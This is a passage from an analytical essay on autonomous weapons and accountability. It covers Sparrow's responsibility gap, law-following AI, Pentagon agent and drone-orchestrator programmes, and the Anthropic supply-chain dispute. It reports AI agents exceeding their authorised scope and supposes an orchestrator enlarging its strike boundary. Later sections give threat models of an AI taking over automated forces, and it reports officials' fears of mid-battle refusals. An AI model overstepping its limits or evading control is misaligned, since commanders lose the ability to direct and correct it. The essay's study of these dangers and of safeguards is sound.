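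Surrender is harder to deal with in advance, because the attack can cause it. After ten vehicles have exploded, the remaining crews have good reason to give up, and some may already be wounded. A smaller box does not prevent this. With artillery, an observer who sees a white flag can at least stop the gunners from firing the next shell.

If civilians are far away, limits set at launch can therefore be enough against incoming missiles and uncrewed vehicles, which have nobody on board to surrender. They can also be enough for a very short attack in a place that people have just checked, but not for an hour-long search for crewed vehicles.

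### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Someone should answer for an unlawful strike. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if a weapon is autonomous enough, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed. He imagined an aircraft with an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has its own reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

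Sparrow's premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this a minimum of respect for the enemy, and thinks that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He then considers each candidate:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it accepts the risk. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
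- **The commander** accepts some risk by sending the weapon, as a gunner accepts that shells can land off target. But if the machine really chooses its targets, the order influences what it does without determining it. Punishing the commander would mean punishing one agent for another's decision.
- **The machine** can be responsible only if people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in a morally serious way would be a kind of person. The army would then have as much reason to protect it as a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of sending it.

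Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to bear full responsibility. He concludes that using the machines would be unethical, because an army would have to either hold no one responsible for deaths or blame its officers unfairly.

This argument does not apply to the 30 drones. Sparrow himself accepted that the autonomous weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The drones have no reasons of their own. If one kills a surrendering crew, it is applying a target profile that people gave it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and holds that fully autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

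Software that keeps learning during use is a harder case. GIGA distinguishes it from software that developers train once and then leave unchanged, and points out that a legal review before deployment cannot cover behaviour learned afterwards. An army can avoid much of this problem by turning off learning before launch. If it doesn't, the people who chose to leave learning on are responsible for the added risk.

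GIGA also sees an "accountability void" in present weapons, because programmers, manufacturers and commanders each understand only part of what happens. This is a real difficulty for investigators, but several people can share blame, and the Minab strike shows that the problem is not specific to autonomous weapons.

### How the law could assign responsibility

Legal scholars have proposed several ways to close the gap. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, recommends Neha Jain's survey of the relevant legal doctrines. One candidate is command responsibility, which makes superiors answerable if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing war crimes but failed to take feasible steps to stop them.

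Command responsibility is hard to apply to a drone because it normally requires a crime by a subordinate, and many crimes require intent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. But a court can judge the commander's own decision to launch the 30 drones, so the commander can be responsible even without a guilty subordinate.

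Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, fits better. If the commander knows that about a third of the strikes will hit civilian vehicles and launches anyway, it is a weak excuse that the software chose the vehicles. A commander who never asked for the test results may also deserve blame, but for negligence rather than recklessness, unless they knew they were taking a serious risk.

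Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was only reckless might escape conviction there. The accountability gap for weapons like the 30 drones is therefore mainly in what prosecutors can charge and prove.

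An army could make proof easier by requiring the commander, before launch, to sign the test results and an estimate of what is in the box. A senior officer could go further and accept responsibility in advance for whatever the drones do. This would partly answer Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the officer would have agreed to the risk. It would also give the officer a strong reason to demand better tests. But the officer could still take the blame for something nobody could have prevented.

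A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even if no individual is found guilty, and it may owe compensation when those acts break the law. If the Zaporizhzhia strike was unlawful, Russia is responsible for it whether a soldier or software picked the propane tanks. The victims' relatives could then have a claim, but they might not learn who made the decision or why.

The claim may also be difficult to enforce. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out that immunity doctrines often protect governments and their agents from liability after they break the law, so they want legal limits built into the AI that governments use.

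### Should a weapon refuse an unlawful order?

Armies already expect people to refuse some orders. A soldier who shoots prisoners cannot normally use a superior's order as a defence, because the order is manifestly unlawful. The protocol also prohibits commanders from ordering that there be no survivors.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, especially those that exercise government power. A law-following AI would be loyal to the people who instruct it, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law to benefit the people it serves when it expects to get away with it. The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In settings such as government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal doesn't require perfect obedience to every law and might let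 an agent take some legal risk.

Part of the case comes from the law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals). According to the summary of the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), agency law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law. This helps prevent principals from profiting from harm their agents cause. A machine with no such duty could be useful to a commander who cannot find a crew willing to fire on prisoners.

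Earlier scholars doubted that engineers could build legal limits into weapons. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Ashley Deeks, who expected this to be difficult because programmers would have to encode every applicable rule of the law of war in advance. They reply that language models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language. However, their proposal covers agents that work through computers, not robots. A model might also interpret the rule on surrender correctly but fail to detect that a crew has surrendered.

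For the 30 drones, it would be more practical to build the refusal into the planning software that people use before launch. The software could keep the drones on the ground until a named officer enters the number of civilian vehicles in the box. This would be closer to questioning an order than refusing it, and would leave a record for investigators.

The main argument against letting software refuse unlawful orders is that it would also refuse some lawful ones. Suppose 1 order in 100 is unlawful, and the software refuses 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 5 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it would correctly refuse 9 and wrongly refuse about 50, and commanders would soon learn to override it. But if half of the orders were unlawful, as might happen under leaders who had turned to atrocities, about 95 per cent of refusals would be correct. The software would be most useful under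 such leaders, but they would also be the most likely to disable it.

If each disputed order went to a second officer, a wrong refusal would only cause a delay. That is acceptable for a planned attack but could be fatal when a missile is approaching. Not firing is not always the safe choice, since an interceptor that does not launch may leave a city undefended. A reasonable rule would let the searching drones decline to attack but never decline an order to stop.

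People could also deceive the software. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, expect AI systems to have less context than humans by default and to be easier to fool. A commander could tell the software that all civilians had left the box. An enemy could also feed it false reports of civilians to make it refuse a lawful attack. Refusal would therefore work best against openly unlawful orders.

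### When no soldier can refuse

Davidson and colleagues treat complete obedience as a danger in itself. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to take part in a coup. If machines loyal to one person replaced them, that check on power would disappear. Aligning the machines more closely with their leader would increase the danger to everyone else.

In one scenario, pressure from a rival power leads a military to replace human soldiers with AI-controlled robots. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. As a result, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that could help the head of state seize power.

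A rough calculation shows how automation could weaken the check. If each drone needs four people, which is within the range for today's small drones, an attack by 30 drones involves 120 people. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one refuses is about 91 per cent. If the drones are autonomous and a crew of five runs all 30, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. One refusal might not stop the attack, but the person who refused could warn others or report the order.

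Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers often follow the people around them. Human conscience is not a reliable safeguard either, since drone pilots have deliberately hunted civilians in Ukraine. The 30 drones could help a small group kill people, but they could not run a ministry or hold a capital for long. Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than today's, but their argument is relevant now because armies are already reducing the number of people needed for each strike.

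They recommend that military AI systems follow the law, that governments buy them from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup. Following the law would not settle every case, because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court might disagree about which orders are legal. Machines that stood down until the dispute ended would not help either side seize power, but they would leave the country undefended if an enemy attacked.

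Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections, but they consider some harder for a leader to remove alone, such as conditions of use that a supplier enforces through the technology. The American memorandum of June 2026 restricts what suppliers may switch off, which works against such protections. Supplier limits are also at issue in the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The government has a good reason for the memorandum's restriction, since a company should not be able to switch off an army during a battle. A legislature could protect against both dangers by requiring its consent before either the supplier or the head of state changes which orders the machines will refuse.

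## Could today's weapons lead to a wider loss of control?

The 30 drones receive a target profile rather than orders in words, so the question of which orders they should refuse does not arise. General-purpose AI agents do receive orders in words, and the Pentagon has begun to place them between commanders and weapons. If such an agent misused its position, a local failure could grow into a wider loss of control over AI. Competition could also lead armies to remove people from one decision after another, and a future misaligned AI could use the automated forces already in place to commit violence.

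### Agents in the chain of command

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents for battle management. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs the project with the military's Pacific, Southern and European commands, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The agents will analyse operational data, recommend courses of action and take over coordination that staff now do by hand. Their planned first uses include predictive targeting. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes agents that scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options within seconds. People keep the authority to decide on targets.

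A network that only recommends is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definitions, but it can still weaken control over the attack, because the commander chooses from a list that software has drawn up. Suppose the brigade needs its road by noon, and the agents offer drones, artillery or bombs as ways to clear the box. A staff officer might have suggested a different road. If the agents leave that option out, the commander may never consider it, even though a person approves every strike. Staff could test for this by writing their own options before they see the agents' list, but this would use up the time the network is meant to save.

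The Pentagon plans to use AI for more than recommendations. In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth foresees agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", according to Hiebert in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The revised targeting doctrine also anticipates AI that initiates actions. For now, the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", a Pentagon official told Bloomberg, as NDTV reported.

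### Orders by voice

In a separate project, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, opened a contest on 13 January together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drone forces. The contest, worth up to $100 million, is for an "orchestrator", software that takes a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and turns it into instructions for a whole fleet, according to the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). Companies had 12 days to enter, and any that fails a stage drops out.

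The Pentagon's drone swarm competition aims to let one service member without special training direct a mixed formation of aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) gives a sample command for the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The competition starts with software alone, then moves to live vehicles. Its later stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition* (2026).

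The Pentagon has not named the companies it selected, but Bloomberg identified some of them. One winning bid came from SpaceX and xAI. Another, from the defence contractor Applied Intuition with Sierra Nevada Corporation and Noda AI, includes an open-source model from OpenAI. People familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that the model would only translate spoken commands and would have no part in targeting. A graphic in the bid shows OpenAI's software inside the orchestrator, between the operator and the machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also entered but was not selected, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*.

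The contest was supposed to take six months. It was still going on in November, and the department planned to publish results only at the end, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. There are therefore no official figures yet on how often the software misunderstands an order.

These figures matter because an orchestrator can misread "clear the area", and the drones will then carry out the wrong instructions exactly. Sahoo's failure of interpretation is therefore possible even with very simple weapons. If the software misreads 1 command in 100 and a commander gives 40 commands in an hour, the chance of at least one misreading is about 33 per cent. If the software repeats each command back and the commander catches nine misreadings out of ten, the chance that at least one goes uncaught is about 4 per cent.

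Reading an order back works well for "move 5 kilometres east" but badly for "threat", because the software can repeat the word correctly and still classify a fishing boat as a threat when the commander would not. It would be safer for the software to mark on a map every object it currently classifies as a threat. The commander could then see the fishing boat and correct the software before anything crossed the line.

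Some defence officials share the concern. Several people told Bloomberg that the Pentagon should confine generative AI to translation and not let it control how drones behave. The two are hard to separate in an order such as the one about Line Bravo, because translating "threat" into something a sensor can detect determines much of what the drones will do.

The contest guidance requires the orchestrator to work with an intermittent connection, and it may eventually have to run without access to the cloud. It must also show operators accurately when they can reach the vehicles and what the vehicles will do alone, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is a good requirement, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that the abort link works may approve an attack they would otherwise have refused, but an accurate display doesn't restore a lost link.

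Hiebert reports that OpenAI's national security chief defended the company's Pentagon contract by pointing out that the military can use the models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them directly into weapons. That safeguard doesn't cover an open-source model, which a contractor can run on its own computers. OpenAI says it would make sure that any use in the contest complied with its policies.

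Even in a demonstration, it can be unclear how much a swarm's commander decides. On 8 January the Pentagon tested a leader drone and three one-way drones that struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. The test was part of Swarm Forge, a project that promises to keep such systems under "meaningful human command", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Seeks Proposals for Autonomous Drone Swarm Initiative*. Either account could fit that phrase, although only Auterion's describes a person choosing the targets.

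### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

By late February 2026 the Pentagon was insisting that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose models already ran on classified networks, wanted to keep exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely.

The company's chief executive set out its reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run such weapons and that the necessary guardrails do not exist, though he wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence. He had offered the department joint research to make the models more reliable, but it had not accepted. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI's ability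 to assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

In its entry to the swarm contest, Anthropic proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent and coordinate a fleet, but not to choose targets. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that this stayed within the company's limits because a human could still monitor the system and stop it. That reasoning depends on the human keeping control of the weapon, which jamming could prevent.

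The Pentagon argues that a supplier that can forbid lawful uses has some power over military operations, though it is neither answerable to voters nor in the chain of command. Officials also worried that a model might refuse a task in the middle of a battle. In court they pointed out that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would break its terms of use. They argued that a refusal during operations could cost lives, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever objected to particular operations. The company had resolved the cases of refusal, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

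Accepting "any lawful use" settles who decides how to use a model, but it doesn't make the model more reliable. However, Directive 3000.09 would require the Pentagon to test a weapon built on Claude whatever the contract allowed, so Anthropic's exception would matter most if officials rushed the tests or waived the senior review.

After the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude its products from military contracts. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March and announced that it would sue, as Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, explained. The Pentagon had used two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court:

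- On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic. The law at issue there concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The other law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority did not require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

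Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. The California ruling still blocks the other designation.

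The Washington ruling could affect safety features at other companies. The majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude might constrain military operations, even if the company could not access the model after delivery. A developer who trains a model to refuse unlawful orders also constrains how a commander can use it. The court gave the government wide latitude on national security, though it did not rule that every such model is a risk. A company that wants military contracts now has a commercial reason to sell a model that refuses less.

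### Agents that exceed their authority

Anthropic's doubts about reliability gained some support later in 2026 from another company's model. Agents at more than one AI company went beyond their authorised scope that year. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

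These findings barely apply to the software that recognises vehicles for a drone. An agent can exceed its scope because it plans over many steps and has tools to act with. The recognition software takes in a picture and returns a label such as "tank" or "not a tank". The label may be wrong, but the software has no tools to do anything else, and testers have to show it vehicles to measure its false-alarm rate. Even if the software never exceeded its scope, a third of the targets an army hit in the box with 20 military vehicles could still be the wrong ones.

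The findings matter much more for an orchestrator, which needs some of the abilities that let agents overstep. For example, an agent ordered to clear the box might extend it to include a car park where it expects more targets. Each drone would accept the new boundary as it accepted the old one, so people could lose control over the attack even if every drone worked correctly.

An instruction to stay within the original box may not be enough, since the agents in the 2026 cases did not always stay within their limits. A safeguard outside the agent would be stronger. For example, each drone could accept a boundary only if a named officer had signed it digitally with a key the agent could not access. The agent could then plan routes and assign targets inside the box, but the drones would reject an unsigned boundary that included the car park. The agent could still make bad choices inside the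 box.

The incidents also don't show that agents want power or would turn weapons on their owners. Developers found the behaviour in general-purpose models, and a military version with fewer tools might behave differently. But armies would be unwise to count on that, because they want agents that keep working when communications fail, without stopping to ask for instructions. Those qualities make it harder to notice when an agent has gone too far.

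### Why armies might remove people step by step

Commanders may hand influence over to agents, so people can lose it even if no agent exceeds its authority. In a fight between two armies, the one that skips human approval can strike sooner. Suppose the faster army gains 3 points and the slower one loses 3, with no change for either if they are equally fast. An army that skips approval also loses 1 point to accidents.

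| | Army B keeps approval | Army B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Army A keeps approval | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| Army A drops approval | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

Army A scores higher by dropping approval whatever army B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both armies drop approval and score −1, although each would have scored 0 if both had kept it.

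The result depends on how much harm accidents do. If each army lost 4 points from them, keeping approval would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Air-defence crews who have seen a friendly aircraft shot down may judge accidents to be that harmful. But an army may count only its own losses, not harm to foreign civilians, so it could drop approval even where the total harm exceeds the military gain.

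An agreement could help both sides, but each would have to check that the other was keeping it, which is difficult when a change in procedure or software turns a supervised drone into an unsupervised one. Diplomatic support is also weakening. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not, according to Hiebert.

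Leaders may automate weapons because they distrust their own officers, as well as for speed. Researchers at Georgetown University who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests found prototypes meant to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. They suggest that China's leaders want such weapons partly to rely less on officers they distrust, after purges that removed more than half of the army's top ranks. Leaders with that motive would have a reason to replace people with machines even without a foreign rival, and an arms agreement would do little to change their minds.

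Suppliers face a similar pressure. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic. Luke Barnes, a researcher at New York University, warned that rewarding the first company to cross an ethical line "starts a race to the bottom". OpenAI kept some limits, so the case is not a pure example of such a race, but it shows that one company's refusal need not delay an army for long.

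### Approval with less and less time

The US Army's use of AI agents in cyber operations shows how the change might look inside a military. Army Cyber Command began in April with agents for a handful of jobs. By October it had planned agents for every role on a network protection team and was using agents for both defence and attack, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said people still check all the agents' work. The command monitors each agent's performance, retrains it if necessary and gradually decides what it may do alone.

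This is a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar technology, and it differs from removing people to keep up with a rival. But human checking can lose its value even if the rule stays the same. Suppose ten people work eight hours a day and between them check 1,000 pieces of agents' work, which gives them nearly five minutes for each. If the agents' output grows tenfold and the number of staff doesn't change, they have about 29 seconds for each, though the command could still truthfully report that a human was in the loop.

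An army could also lose control through a series of small steps. If it hands over 15 per cent of its remaining human decisions each year, people will make only about 20 per cent of the original decisions after ten years, though no single year's change would look dramatic. The outcome depends on whether the army ever takes a task back. A useful measure would be the number of tasks that commanders return to human review after an agent performs badly. If that number stayed at zero for years, either the agents would be excellent or nobody would be willing to take a task back.

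### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could speed up such changes across the American armed forces. Hegseth announced it on 30 September and wants it to have some of the powers of a separate military service. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander. It also directs the services to create career fields for robotics. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but the memo says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

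The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying an enemy's expensive weapons with inexpensive ones. Remotely piloted drones could serve this mission, so it does not require removing people from decisions on force. But a large fleet with a pilot for every aircraft is expensive to staff, so a command that must save money has a reason to want one operator for many drones. The orchestrator contest has the same aim, and Max Strasiser, who helps lead the team setting up the command, promotes the software as a way to reduce operators' workload.

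A single headquarters could also improve control by requiring the same abort tests and records for every drone, whereas separate programmes now set their own. But if it bought one orchestrator for the whole force, a single flaw could affect every unit at once. Davidson and colleagues advise buying military AI from several suppliers, which would reduce that danger, though the systems would work together less smoothly.

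### Gradual disempowerment

Handing over military decisions one at a time would be part of a wider process that some researchers fear. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control over its future even if no AI seizes power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do these things more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Citizens might still be able to vote but have little influence through voting.

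They also expect the effects to reinforce each other. A company that earns more by replacing its workers can lobby for rules that make it easier to replace more of them. A government that gets its revenue from such companies has less to fear from unhappy citizens. This can happen without anyone intending it, and each decision can be reasonable for the person who makes it.

Armed forces matter to this argument because a ruler with an automated army would no longer need the goodwill of large numbers of soldiers, even if the machines followed every lawful order. Beyond the danger of a coup, even an entirely legitimate government could grow less attentive to its citizens over decades.

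History gives some reason for doubt. Many democracies ended conscription and cut their armies without taking away anyone's vote, so citizens' influence doesn't depend only on their military usefulness. Today's drones also need people to build, charge, arm and launch them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that earlier governments still needed workers and taxpayers, and that the danger comes when AI replaces people in every role at once. That reply is reasonable, but it means that autonomous weapons alone could not bring about the outcome they describe, because most of the change would have to happen in civilian life.

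A slow process leaves time to respond. Voters and legislatures could require armies to keep enough trained people to operate without AI, just as ships' crews can still learn to navigate without satellites. Such a rule would be an easy target for budget cuts, because its yearly cost would be obvious and people would see the benefit only if something went wrong.

### A ready means of violence

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI with hostile aims, but if one did emerge, automated forces might make it more dangerous. An AI that exists only as software would have to work through people or machines to hurt anyone. Human soldiers might refuse its orders or ask who had sent them, while drones that take orders over a network would carry them out if they appeared valid.

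The AI would first need official authority over the forces or unauthorised access to them, and people would have to be unable to revoke it. The AI could gain official authority through an orchestrator, which is software that armies are designing to command many kinds of vehicle from one place.

The main argument against this path is that today's automated forces are poorly suited to taking power. A stock of 10,000 one-way drones can make at most 10,000 strikes. That could kill a huge number of people, but it would use up the drones, and soldiers would have no reason to arm more. To hold on to power, an AI would also need automated factories, transport and repair, or people willing to do the work. Armies with human crews could fight back in the meantime.

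Nuclear weapons are a more serious case, because a few of them could do permanent damage without resupply. Hiebert reports that a commission that advised the summit in Spain recommended that no AI programme should ever be able to authorise a nuclear strike. Such a rule addresses this danger much more directly than limits on small drones would.

People who fear superintelligence often object that an AI far more capable than humans would not need an army's drones, since it could persuade people to act for it or develop its own technology. If they are right, a ban on autonomous weapons would offer almost no protection against such an AI. A superintelligence that wanted drones could also find a way to get them built.

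This reply is strong for a superintelligence but much weaker for less capable AI. Suppose a superintelligence that tried to seize power would succeed 95 per cent of the time without automated forces and 97 per cent with them, a difference of only 2 percentage points. A less capable AI that can run a military campaign but cannot invent new technology might succeed 5 per cent of the time without the forces and 25 per cent with them, a difference of 20 points. These figures are invented, but they show why automated forces would matter most in the period before superintelligence, if it ever arrives.

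Automated forces could also bring forward what Joe Carlsmith describes as the first critical try, the first time AI systems could overpower everyone. AI systems that could use weapons people had already built would need less ability of their own to reach that point, and developers would have had less time to learn from weaker systems. A less capable AI would probably also be easier to catch, which offsets some of the danger.

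Simple physical safeguards are therefore more useful than the argument about superintelligence implies. An army could require a soldier to remove a pin by hand before a drone's warhead can arm. A superintelligence might persuade the soldier to remove it, but the pin would stop a less capable agent with access only to the network.
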